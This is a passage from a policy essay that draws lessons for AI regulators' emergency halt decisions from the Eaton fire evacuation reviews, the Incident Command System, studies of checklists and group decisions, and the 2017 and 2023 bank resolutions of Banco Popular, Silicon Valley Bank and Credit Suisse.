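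Citygate concluded that there was "no failure" by the commanders to request orders sooner, since they could not reasonably have known that the fire had turned. It also notes that the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until 5:13, well after the alert. That is a poor defence of the timing, because fires were already burning ahead of the front. Jarvie, in *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response*, writes that dispatchers had received at least 14 reports of fire in west Altadena before the order went out. The argument about what the commanders knew is more convincing. Falling power lines were starting fires all over Altadena, so a burning house west of Lake Avenue was ambiguous evidence, and smoke cut visibility in places to 50 or 75 yards. But ambiguous evidence could still have justified a warning. A needless warning does much less harm than a needless order, so by the reasoning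 in the password case, a lower probability is enough to justify one.

What was said in one phone call that night is still in dispute. The officer running field operations called the incident commander at 11:24 p.m., and they spoke for six minutes. McChrystal Group's original review reported that field staff remembered suggesting, a little before midnight, an evacuation of the foothills from Altadena west to La Cañada. The command staff did not remember this. Citygate then examined text messages sent just after the call, which named two zones in Sierra Madre, a town to the east, and added "All along the foothill". A May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) states that the texts do not confirm the earlier account. They do not disprove it either, because nobody kept a record of the call.

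The messages do suggest that neither officer knew the county had already ordered both Sierra Madre zones to evacuate. The order went out at 11:08. At 11:30 the field officer asked for the zones to be added, and the commander answered that they were in the queue. A shared log of orders and rejected suggestions would have shown them the order, and it would also have settled the later argument about the call.

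### What the reviews found, and what critics said about them

McChrystal Group blamed a series of weaknesses, chiefly unclear authority combined with too few people and poor equipment, and found "no single point of failure". The sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies and a 38-year-old dispatch system. The Office of Emergency Management had 37 employees for a county of ten million people, while New York City had more than 200 for 8.5 million. Officers could not share information reliably because mobile coverage was poor and their agencies used unconnected systems. Some residents received no alert, possibly because power cuts had shut down phone masts, and others had to click a link to read the whole message. According to extracts from the review that Los Angeles County published, a phrase on social media, "The fire is moving east", also made people west of Lake Avenue less willing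 to leave.

Critics objected that the review did not explain the delay. McChrystal Group stated in its slides that the review was not an investigation or a critique. Thomas Cova, a geographer who studies evacuations, told Jarvie that it never answered the biggest question, why alerts for west Altadena came so late. Castleman and colleagues wrote that the review seemed to play down how early the fire had threatened the area. Art Botterell, a former state emergency official, complained that reviews of this kind tend to blame shortages of money and staff without addressing the structure of emergency management. He said that when several agencies share responsibility, none of them takes it.

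Declining to assign blame helps a review because people speak more freely to a reviewer who cannot punish them. But a review can identify which decision came late, and what information did not reach the person making it, without punishing anyone. Citygate tried to do this in 2026, though its position was awkward because the fire department whose decisions it judged had initiated the work. Citygate had also written the review of the 2018 Woolsey fire, which killed three people in the same county, and the county had then hired it to see that its recommendations took effect.

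The Woolsey review had already called for better coordination between agencies, faster alerts and regular tabletop exercises for senior officials. By 2022, according to a county supervisor, the county had carried out 80% of the recommendations. LAist's *When the next fire hits, you may be on your own* compares the two reviews and finds many of the same shortcomings in both, although the fire department rejects the comparison on the grounds that the winds of 2025 were unprecedented. The county had improved in some ways, sending more than 80 alerts during the January fires after sending none through its mass notification tools during Woolsey. But the percentage of recommendations completed was a poor indicator of whether officers would know who could order an evacuation.

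Other investigators have since examined many of the same issues. *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026) describes the Fire Safety Research Institute's 724-page final report, published in October. The state auditor published another report on 1 December, which mainly criticised late alerts, poor communication and gaps in planning (*Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires*, 2026). California's emergency agency has completed only six of the more than 100 after-action reports it has owed since 2017, according to LAist (2026).

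The county has made one change that bears directly on the delay. Whenever the fire department orders a zone to evacuate, it now puts the neighbouring zones under a warning. The county's chief executive, Nicchitta (2026), reported this to the supervisors in August in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*. Had this rule existed in 2025, the nine o'clock order for the zones just east of Lake Avenue would have put the zones across the street under a warning. Residents there would have been warned more than six hours earlier, when most of them were still awake, without anyone needing to know which way the fire was going. But 19 months after the fire, the document meant to settle who decides what was still a draft under review by department heads.

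### The Incident Command System

The officers at the Rose Bowl were working under the Incident Command System, the standard American method for managing emergencies. It began as a response to wildfires that killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 structures in California over 13 days in the autumn of 1970, while fire services used different radio frequencies, job titles and chains of command. Congress paid the US Forest Service to develop a better system with California's fire agencies, including the Los Angeles County Fire Department. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush ordered federal agencies to adopt a national system built around it, and the government made adoption a condition of preparedness grants to states and cities.

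One incident commander is in overall charge. If several agencies have legal authority over the same emergency, their senior officers form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives, while each agency keeps its own powers. Below them, four sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance, and each supervisor should oversee about five people. The commanders write down their objectives for a fixed operational period, often 12 hours, and then review them. When command changes hands, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, and everyone is told who is in charge and from what time.

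An oversight body could adopt much of this with little effort. The rule on handovers would have helped the NRC in 2011, when the commissioners could not tell whether Jaczko was acting under emergency powers. Written objectives for a fixed period resemble an interim measure with an expiry date.

There is little evidence that the Incident Command System improves results. Most studies describe emergencies in which agencies used it and have no comparison group. Jessica Jensen and Steven Thompson reviewed the research in 2016 and found few studies of how well it works. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre examined its use in nine disasters and concluded that it works best among people who have trained together and face tasks they know. A regulator's lawyers and an AI company's engineers would usually be strangers,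 and the event might be new to all of them.

The Eaton fire also exposed a weakness in managing by objectives. The commanders' strategy was to protect lives where the fire emerged from the mountains and to keep the alerts ahead of it. According to Citygate, the strategy worked in the east for hours, and commanders had "no process" for looking beyond it to plan for a fire spreading rapidly from house to house. Citygate recommends that commanders in dangerous fires appoint a specialist whose only duty is to advise them on whether the strategy is still working. Victor Stello played a similar role at Three Mile Island when he told Mattson that the hydrogen bubble could not explode.

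### Checklists and reviews under test

Researchers have tested some of the simpler tools in controlled experiments. In the best-known trial of crisis checklists, *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and heavy bleeding. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its emergencies with written checklists and the other half from memory. Teams missed 23% of the critical steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists, and every team did better with checklists.

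The trial measured whether teams carried out the right steps on simulated patients, so it could not show that checklists save lives. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had introduced a different checklist, which staff go through in every operation. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference small enough to be chance. Perhaps some staff ticked the boxes without making the checks. People who use a list once a year in an emergency may be less likely to do that, but they are more likely to forget that the list exists.

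More studies support after-action reviews. A 2013 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. People and teams who held a review outperformed those who did not by 0.67 standard deviations, so the average participant with a review did better than about 75% of those without one. A 2021 meta-analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur covered 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

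These numbers are weak evidence about documents like McChrystal Group's. The reviews in the two meta-analyses were mostly short discussions in which people who had just done a task talked about specific moments from it, then tried a similar task. Los Angeles received a report of more than 130 pages from outside consultants eight months after the fire, and the officers who need its lessons may not face another such night for years. An AI oversight body could hold short reviews like those in the studies. If a board suspends a product on Friday and restores it on Monday, its members can spend half an hour on Tuesday discussing who called whom and what they wished they had known. They could do the same after false alarms, which are likely to be much more common than disasters and would give them the repeated practice that the experiments relied on.

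The evidence on drills is weaker, and the two fires of January 2025 illustrate why. McChrystal Group credits the Palisades response with coordination between agencies, resources positioned in advance and tested evacuation plans. Twelve people died in that fire, compared with 19 in the Altadena fire. But the Palisades fire began in daylight, in a community used to wildfires, while Altadena burned at night. Nobody can separate the effect of the rehearsals from these differences. The same difficulty will arise with exercises for AI emergencies, since real emergencies are too few and too different to compare.

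### Groups, individuals and pressure

At Three Mile Island and Fukushima the argument was about whether one person or several should decide. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan tested a version of this question in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2005). Princeton students played central bankers. A simulated economy suffered a shock at a random moment, and players had to detect it from noisy unemployment and inflation figures, then move the interest rate to correct it. Each rate change lost them points, so acting on a false signal lowered their score, as did waiting too long. Students played alone and in groups of five, which sometimes decided by majority and sometimes had to be unanimous.

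Blinder and Morgan found no significant difference in speed between groups and individuals, though they had expected groups to be slower. They found no difference between majority voting and unanimity either. The groups also scored about three points higher than individuals on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, published in 2008, groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four.

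This supports committees, with a large reservation about speed. Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much data players saw before they acted, not in minutes, and the group members were already in one room, looking at the same screen. In the password case, most of the delay would come before any discussion starts. The experiment gives no reason to think that a chairman would be quicker once everyone has gathered with the same facts, but it did not measure how long gathering takes.

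The students also had no cause to feel threatened. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that people and organisations under threat tend to take in less information and fall back on responses they know well, and that control moves up to fewer people. This can help if the threat is familiar, because the well-practised response is probably right, but it does harm when the situation has changed. They reviewed studies of individuals, groups and organisations, and presented the link across all three levels as a theory to be tested.

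The night of the Eaton fire fits the theory in some respects. The commanders relied on the pattern of the 1993 fire, concentrated on the east, where houses were burning, and spent part of the critical period on a laboratory that turned out to be in no immediate danger. But they were also short of aircraft, crews and information, and people with plenty of attention to spare might have made the same choices. The theory still gives a reason to settle thresholds and duties before a crisis, since members will find it harder to consider alternatives during one.

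### Can anyone plan for the event nobody foresaw?

Planners tend to prepare for the last emergency, or for one they know how to handle, as the sociologist Lee Clarke argued in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. He called some plans "fantasy documents", because organisations wrote them for disasters they had no experience of managing and used them mainly to reassure the public. A bad plan may be worse than none if it stops people from noticing that events have departed from it. Altadena gives this criticism some support. State maps did not class it as a high-hazard area, land west of the canyon had not burned since the 1930s, and the boundary at Lake Avenue made sense for a fire that spread east.

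The usual reply is that even a new kind of event mostly requires familiar actions. Whatever caused the fire to turn, somebody had to combine scattered reports, choose which zones to alert and send the alert. A planner in 2024 could not have predicted the path of the Eaton fire, but could have required a warning for neighbouring zones and told commanders what to do if every aircraft was grounded. The second rule would take effect when commanders lost information from the air. An AI regulator might similarly require that an AI system lose access to customers' computers if its developer cannot produce the system's logs within a few hours.

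This reply has limits, because rules that work without a forecast have to cover more people than will turn out to be in danger, and residents who receive several needless warnings may ignore the next one. Rehearsal also carries a risk. If Staw and colleagues are right, people under threat will do what they have practised, so a board that has rehearsed only the theft of a model will tend to mistake other crises for theft. Exercises should therefore vary, and some should include a fact that makes the written plan wrong.

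The surgical trial suggests which parts of a regulator's work belong on a checklist. Doctors already know how to treat cardiac arrest, and the list helps them remember the steps under stress. Regulators also have steps that are right in almost any crisis. Staff should order the company to preserve its logs, find out who took a measurement and where, confirm that enough members can vote, and record the time and reasons for each decision. The missing check on the helicopter reading at Three Mile Island was a step of this sort. Arriaga's results give fair grounds to expect that regulators would miss fewer of these steps with a checklist, though nobody has tested one on them.

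They offer much less help with the decision to halt. Regulators have no body of past cases showing which AI systems will cause harm if left running, as surgeons have medical research showing which drug to give. The company under investigation may also hold most of the evidence and have reasons to present it favourably, whereas surgeons can read a patient's heart monitor directly. Blinder and Morgan's game comes closer, since its players had to act on uncertain signals. But they all knew what counted as a good result, and their scores were calculated by a formula. Members of a real board may disagree about how much a needless halt matters, and customers or ministers will be trying to change their minds while they vote.

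## Closing a bank over a weekend: Banco Popular, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Bank regulators have more practice than most officials at stopping a company within hours. A bank makes loans that last for years with money its depositors can withdraw at any time, so even a bank with sound loans fails if enough depositors want their money back at once. An exchange can slow a panic by halting trading for a few minutes, but a bank that stops paying its depositors has in effect failed. Regulators therefore try to close or sell a failing bank while branches and markets are shut, usually between Friday evening and Monday morning.

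Since the 2008 financial crisis, many countries have passed laws on resolution, in which an authority takes over a failing bank, makes its shareholders and some of its lenders bear the losses, and keeps its deposits and payments working. In Spain in 2017, and in the United States and Switzerland in March 2023, officials decided what to do with a failing bank in about two days. EU judges have upheld the Spanish decision, the American one has stood, and a Swiss court has annulled part of the Swiss one.

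### Banco Popular, June 2017

Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, still carried heavy losses on property loans from the 2008 crash. Depositors began to withdraw their money after the bank admitted errors in its accounts in April 2017 and its chairman told shareholders that it needed new capital or a buyer.

EU law had already set out the procedure. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, decides whether a bank is "failing or likely to fail". If the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency in Brussels, then finds that no private rescue is likely to work in time and that resolution is in the public interest, it adopts a scheme that states who will bear the losses and what will happen to the business. The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object. Within the first 12 of those hours, it can also ask the Council, where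 the member states' ministers sit, to object on the ground that resolution is not in the public interest or that the scheme should draw a materially different sum from the banks' common rescue fund. If either body objects to the details, the SRB has eight hours to change them. A national authority, which in Spain is the FROB, then carries out the scheme.

The SRB had started work before the sequence formally began. On 23 May it hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value Popular. On Saturday 3 June it told the FROB to look for buyers, and the FROB approached five banks. Popular's board had been trying to sell the bank since May, so some of the five had already examined its accounts.

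On Monday 5 June, customers were withdrawing money so fast that Popular asked the Bank of Spain for emergency loans twice in one day. The ECB raised no objection to the Bank of Spain lending through Thursday, but Popular had received only part of the money when the Bank of Spain said it could lend no more. On Tuesday, Popular's board told the ECB that the bank was likely to fail. The ECB reached the same conclusion, because Popular would soon be unable to pay its debts, and informed the SRB. Deloitte delivered its valuation of Popular the same day. Its central estimate was minus €2 billion and its worst case was minus €8 billion, according to CaixaBank Research. Its best case was slightly above zero.

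Santander, Spain's largest bank, submitted the only bid at 3:12 on Wednesday morning. The SRB adopted its scheme, the Commission endorsed it, and the FROB carried it out, all before the stock market opened at nine. The FROB cancelled Popular's shares and its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards a bank's capital because the bank can cancel them under crisis conditions set in advance. It converted the safer tier 2 bonds into new shares and sold those to Santander for one euro (SRB, 2017). Popular's branches opened as usual that morning, and no taxpayer money went into the sale.

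The SRB's resolution plan of December 2016 assumed that it would turn some of Popular's debts into shares and keep the bank independent. More capital would not have stopped customers from leaving, so the SRB sold the bank instead. It could switch within days because the law already listed several tools and the conditions for using each.

A warning meant to help officials prepare probably made the run on Popular worse, though the withdrawals had other causes too. On 31 May, Reuters reported that the SRB's chair had warned EU officials that the bank might have to be wound down.

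### Eight years of lawsuits over one night

Popular's shareholders lost their entire investment, and many sued. On 1 June 2022 the EU's General Court dismissed the main challenges to the resolution scheme, according to Agence Europe's *General Court of EU dismisses appeals against Banco Popular resolution scheme*. The judges accepted a provisional valuation because the law allows one in an emergency. The SRB noted that they also rejected a claim for damages and ordered the applicants to pay the costs.

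EU law also requires a valuation after the sale, to check whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency. Deloitte found that they would not, and in 2020 the SRB refused compensation. Investors objected that Deloitte had also valued the bank before the sale and was not independent, but the General Court upheld the refusal. Using the same firm for both valuations was still a needless risk. The later valuation lets officials act on a rough figure overnight, because anyone harmed by that figure can claim money afterwards.

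In June 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that investors should have sued the Commission, not the SRB. According to Chambers' *No standing without direct legal effect*, an article about a later bank case, the court held that the SRB's scheme has no legal force until the Commission endorses it. Older rulings bar EU agencies from making broad policy choices alone, so a body with political responsibility has to adopt the decision. The endorsement for Popular, European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017), gives its reasons in five short numbered paragraphs and mostly states that the Commission agrees with the SRB. According to an SRB statement, the Court of Justice confirmed in a case about the Latvian bank ABLV that the SRB does not need this endorsement when it leaves a failing bank to ordinary insolvency.

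This arrangement requires ratification within hours. It solves the problem the NRC's commissioners had in 2011, when none of them could say whether the chairman's emergency powers applied. But the Commission can't check a valuation or find another buyer in a few hours before dawn. Its endorsement shows that a politically accountable body accepted responsibility, but is weak evidence that anyone looked for mistakes.

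One set of claims remained open, from investors who said misleading accounts had led them to buy Popular's shares. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2022 and 2024 that they could not sue Santander if they had waited until after the resolution. In September 2025, it announced that claims filed before the resolution do bind Santander (*Banco Popular*, 2025). The sale has stood through all of these cases, but Santander may end up paying more than the original price.

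### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, held deposits for thousands of technology start-ups and had about $209 billion in assets. More than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion for Friday.

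California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday morning, during business hours, and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks. The FDIC announced that insured customers would have their money by Monday. Uninsured depositors would receive part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. Companies with payrolls to meet did not know how much they had lost, and customers of other regional banks began moving their deposits.

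The FDIC spent the weekend trying to sell Silicon Valley Bank and received two offers. One bidder's board had not approved its offer, and the FDIC calculated that accepting the other would cost more than liquidating the bank.

A 1991 law requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least, which often leaves uninsured depositors with losses. The law allows one exception, for systemic risk, which two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend in writing. The Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the exception would reduce the harm. The Secretary must notify two congressional committees within three days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) must review the decision afterwards, and banks,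 not taxpayers, must cover the loss.

Both boards voted unanimously on Sunday 12 March, and Janet Yellen, the Treasury Secretary, approved the exception. At 6:15 that evening, before Asian markets opened, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly announced that all depositors would have access to all their money on Monday, while shareholders and some lenders would lose theirs. New York's regulator had closed a second bank, Signature, that day, and its depositors received the same protection. The Federal Reserve also opened a new lending programme for other banks.

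This reversed what the FDIC had announced on Friday, but the agencies held their decision in the sense used here, because they changed it through a procedure Congress had written 32 years earlier and published their reasons. The case also weakens the usual argument for a single decision-maker. Two boards and a cabinet secretary, consulting a president, agreed within a weekend, largely because the law already specified the question each had to answer and the number of votes required.

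The guarantee calmed depositors but did not end the crisis. Over the next two weeks, Yellen gave shifting answers about whether uninsured depositors at other banks would get the same protection, and a third bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May. The FDIC sold most of Silicon Valley Bank to First Citizens at the end of March. The FDIC estimated that covering uninsured deposits at the two banks cost about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks, mostly large ones. Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company sued the FDIC for about $1.9 billion it had on deposit at the bank, citing the Sunday evening promise to protect all depositors.

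### What the American reviews said about preparation

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure seven weeks after it happened. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times the average for similar banks, and were slow to turn them into orders. The bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022. On its last night, it could not pledge its bonds quickly enough to raise the cash it needed. Rehearsal would probably have helped, because moving collateral is a mechanical task with a known right answer, unlike most of what commanders faced in Altadena.

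The GAO also found that supervisors had seen Silicon Valley Bank's problems but escalated them too slowly. US law has a trigger for early action against weak banks, but it depends on their capital, and Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital looked healthy until its final week. The GAO has asked Congress to add triggers based on other warning signs. The trigger for stolen model weights in California's SB 53 similarly comes too late.

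The FDIC's review of Signature Bank found that the agency had struggled for years to staff its examination team for the bank. The FDIC's record on selling failed banks was mixed. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC only in December 2022, three months before it failed. The FDIC usually prepares a sale for weeks and gives bidders time to study the loans, but for Silicon Valley Bank it had a weekend. In 2024 the agency began requiring the largest banks to be able to open their records to bidders at short notice, but its inspector general found that year that preparations for the failure of large regional banks were still incomplete.

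### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. It had been losing customers' trust for months, and they withdrew about 110 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. On Wednesday 15 March 2023, days after the American bank failures, its largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and its shares fell sharply. That evening the Swiss financial regulator (FINMA) and the Swiss National Bank said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the National Bank would lend to it if necessary.

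The next day the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, issued an emergency ordinance. Swiss law had no public liquidity backstop, a state guarantee that lets a central bank lend to a failing bank without adequate security. Other countries already had one, according to the Swiss finance ministry (Département fédéral des finances). The Federal Council had approved the outline of a Swiss backstop a year earlier, but parliament had not yet received a bill.

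FINMA also had a resolution plan that would have cancelled Credit Suisse's shares and AT1 bonds and converted about 57 billion francs of its other bonds into new shares, leaving the bank with new owners and much more capital. Amendments to the Banking Act that took effect on 1 January 2023 gave these steps a clear legal basis. FINMA prepared the orders that weekend as a fallback.

The government chose a takeover by UBS, Credit Suisse's larger Swiss rival. Officials doubted that more capital would stop customers from leaving, and converting bonds held by Americans might have breached US securities law. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among governments, concluded in October 2023 that the plan had been a workable alternative.

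On the evening of Sunday 19 March, the government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for three billion francs in UBS shares. The ordinance let the deal go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The state guaranteed 100 billion francs of National Bank loans and up to nine billion of UBS's losses. At eight o'clock, the government added Article 5a to the ordinance, which let FINMA order a bank to write off capital (finews.asia, *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*). FINMA used it the same day to cancel AT1 bonds with a nominal value of about 16.5 billion francs.

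Shareholders therefore received three billion francs and the bondholders nothing, although shareholders normally lose their money first. On Monday, the EU's banking authorities confirmed that shareholders would still be the first to lose money in the EU.

A six-member parliamentary committee approved the guarantees in parliament's name. The law called for parliament to ratify the decision afterwards, but when the lower house voted the credits down in April, the vote had no effect because the committee had already bound the state.

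### The inquiry and the courts

The Swiss parliament set up a commission of inquiry, the PUK, which met 45 times between June 2023 and December 2024. It blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the collapse and credited the authorities with preventing a global crisis. It also criticised FINMA for granting the bank generous relief on its capital requirements, and the government for taking too long over the liquidity backstop. Officials had held some crucial meetings in 2022 without proper minutes, so the new finance minister took office in January 2023 with incomplete information. The Federal Council welcomed the positive verdict on its crisis management.

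About 3,000 bondholders went to court. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled FINMA's order to write off the bonds in a lead case, according to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025). The bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a "viability event", broadly that the bank needed public support to strengthen its capital and avoid insolvency. FINMA argued that the state's help met this condition. The court found that the help was liquidity, meaning cash to pay departing customers, and that Credit Suisse still had enough capital on 19 March. FINMA had publicly said much the same about the bank's capital four days earlier.

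FINMA had no contractual basis for cancelling the bonds, so it needed a basis in statute. The court held that the statute had to be clear because the cancellation seriously interfered with property rights. It found the Banking Act too vague and held that Article 5a violated the constitution's limits on emergency ordinances. JURIST reported in *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) that, on the day of the judgment, the Federal Council published new rules on FINMA's write-down powers that put bondholders ahead of shareholders.

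FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's highest court (FINMA, 2025). The lower court then suspended the other AT1 cases to wait for the outcome. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three investors access to confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 22 October (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

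Chervet and Schank (2026) write in *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat* that legal journals have attacked the ruling as far too formalistic. A commentary from CDBF, a banking-law centre in Geneva, objects that the judges read the bonds like any other contract and ignored their purpose, which is to absorb losses in a crisis. These critics have a point, since investors received high interest for accepting that risk. But the bonds defined when the risk would arise, and the government could have written Article 5a into ordinary law years earlier, when nobody's money was at stake.

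If the annulment stands, it is unclear who will pay. UBS may be liable for billions, according to Clancy and Wilkes (2025) in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*. The court has not yet decided whether the write-off must be reversed.

The rest of the rescue has fared better in court. In May 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against the state by a couple who had bought Credit Suisse shares between 10 and 15 March 2023 (CDBF, *State responsibility (Act I)*). That October it dismissed a second claim, for about 141,000 francs, from a man who argued that the government should have acted in autumn 2022 (Bundesgericht, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). The written reasons appeared in September 2026. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that the judges considered the conditions for emergency law met but left some questions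 open. In July 2026 an appeals court in New York also rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026).

### What made the decisions last

One objection to comparing these cases is that Credit Suisse was the hardest. Its balance sheet was more than twice as large as Silicon Valley Bank's, it traded with banks around the world, and it failed in a week when investors were already frightened. Officials closing a medium-sized bank like Spain's Banco Popular can follow their timetable more easily. On this view, the Swiss improvised because they had to, and the legal trouble that followed was worth accepting to prevent something worse.

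Credit Suisse's size explains some of the difference, but the Swiss also had the most warning. Credit Suisse's customers had been leaving since the autumn, while Silicon Valley Bank went from announcing a loss to closing in about 36 hours. Size also cannot explain why some parts of the Swiss rescue survived in court and another has not, since all were made in the same emergency.

Bonuses provide the clearest comparison. In May 2023 the finance ministry cancelled or cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. It relied on Article 10a of the Banking Act, which parliament had passed years earlier for banks that receive state aid. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the ministry in 2025, holding that the law permitted only a temporary suspension, according to Bilanz. The Supreme Court reversed this decision in a judgment published on 15 October 2026, which *Bonuses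 for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) summarises. La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) reports that the court found Article 10a a sufficient basis and said public money should not pay for bonuses from the years in which the crisis developed.

Both orders took property from people connected with Credit Suisse after its rescue. The bonus order, which rested on an old statute, has survived at the Supreme Court, but the write-down, which relied partly on a clause written on a Sunday night, has failed at the first court to hear it. The comparison is imperfect because bankers' bonuses attract less sympathy than bondholders' savings, and the bondholders lost far more money. The Supreme Court may also save the write-down, since it has just criticised the same lower court for reading a crisis law too narrowly. Even then, FINMA will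 have spent more than three years without knowing whether its order was lawful.

A legal basis written beforehand is therefore the best-supported explanation among the features these cases share. It also explains most of the American result, although the losers there had less reason to sue, because the systemic-risk exception gave money to depositors and spread the cost over many banks, whereas the Spanish and Swiss schemes took everything from particular investors. AI regulators will often have to act under laws written for other purposes, as the US government did when it used export-control law against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such orders are likely to be challenged as Article 5a was.

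The evidence for a fixed timetable is weaker, because the authorities met their deadline in all three cases, and the opening of Asian markets on Monday set the deadline for the Americans and the Swiss. Unlike a market opening, the EU's 12-hour and 24-hour limits prevented the Commission and the Council from delaying a scheme they disliked by saying nothing, and made clear in advance who had to be available overnight.

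Valuation mattered more after the decision than in making it. Deloitte's estimate for Banco Popular spanned more than nine billion euros, which would have been little help in setting a price. But it let the SRB show judges that an outside expert had worked on the figures before the sale. UBS had a weekend to study Credit Suisse and later recorded an accounting gain of about $29 billion on the purchase. Former shareholders are still arguing in court that UBS paid them too little, and Bilanz's *Wie das CS-Debakel juristisch bewertet wird* (2026) asks how anyone could value a bank that was about to close. The auction of Silicon Valley Bank failed partly because bidders had no time to value it.

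An AI regulator could prepare the equivalent cheaply by asking an outside auditor, before any crisis, to estimate each month what a day's suspension of a widely used AI system would cost its customers, including hospitals or payment firms that have no substitute. The estimate would be rough, but it would give the chair in the password case a figure for C.

Announcing the failure and the rescue together probably helped too, though three cases are too few to prove it. The SRB published its decision after Santander had signed, so Popular's customers learned of both in the same message. The FDIC announced Silicon Valley Bank's failure on Friday before it could say who would lose money, and depositors at other banks spent two days fearing the worst. It had little choice, because it had closed the bank in the middle of a working morning. The Swiss authorities had more choice. On Wednesday they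 could have promised Credit Suisse loans without vouching for its capital, which they needed to describe differently on Sunday.

These preparations help only if officials trust the plan. FINMA had a plan with a statutory basis but did not use it, because ministers thought it would frighten markets more than a takeover would. The SRB had never resolved a bank before Popular either, but it was working with a smaller bank and a willing buyer. A regulator's playbook for a very large AI developer may also go unused if nobody has worked out what would happen to the developer's customers the following Monday. A tabletop exercise with the ministers who would have to sign the order could reveal this problem in advance.

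Expiry dates worked for only part of the Swiss rescue. An emergency ordinance lapses after six months unless the government sends parliament a bill, which forced the Federal Council to propose a permanent backstop in September 2023. But the order to cancel the bonds took effect at once, and an expiry date could not have restored them. By the time judges annulled the order, UBS had absorbed Credit Suisse, and the bonds' issuer no longer existed. Officials who are unsure whether the law lets them act should prefer a step they can undo. For an AI regulator, that could mean suspending an agent, which it can reverse in an afternoon, rather than ordering the developer to delete the model's weights, which can't be restored afterward.

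## Automatic trading halts in the United States and China

The officials who dealt with Banco Popular and Credit Suisse had to decide overnight whether to step in. Stock exchanges use a formula to make a smaller decision, whether to halt trading. A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that stops all trading for a fixed time once a share index has moved by a set percentage since the previous day's close. This cooling-off period begins and ends without a vote, so nobody can delay it and investors have no official to lobby. American exchanges adopted such a rule in 1988, and it stopped trading four times in March 2020. China introduced one at the start of 2016 and dropped it after four trading days.

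### The crash of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. President Reagan gave a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady 60 days to explain why. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced much of the selling to a few institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fall. Three of them sold just under $2 billion of shares that Monday, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. The strategy relied on there being enough buyers, and there were too few once everybody tried to sell at the same time.

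Trading broke down arbitrarily that week anyway. The New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged, telephone lines jammed, and exchanges halted particular shares and options at different times. Some of these stoppages damaged other markets. Traders who normally bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares relied on the order system, and when it failed, the futures market lost those buyers. Futures then fell further, which dragged share prices down.

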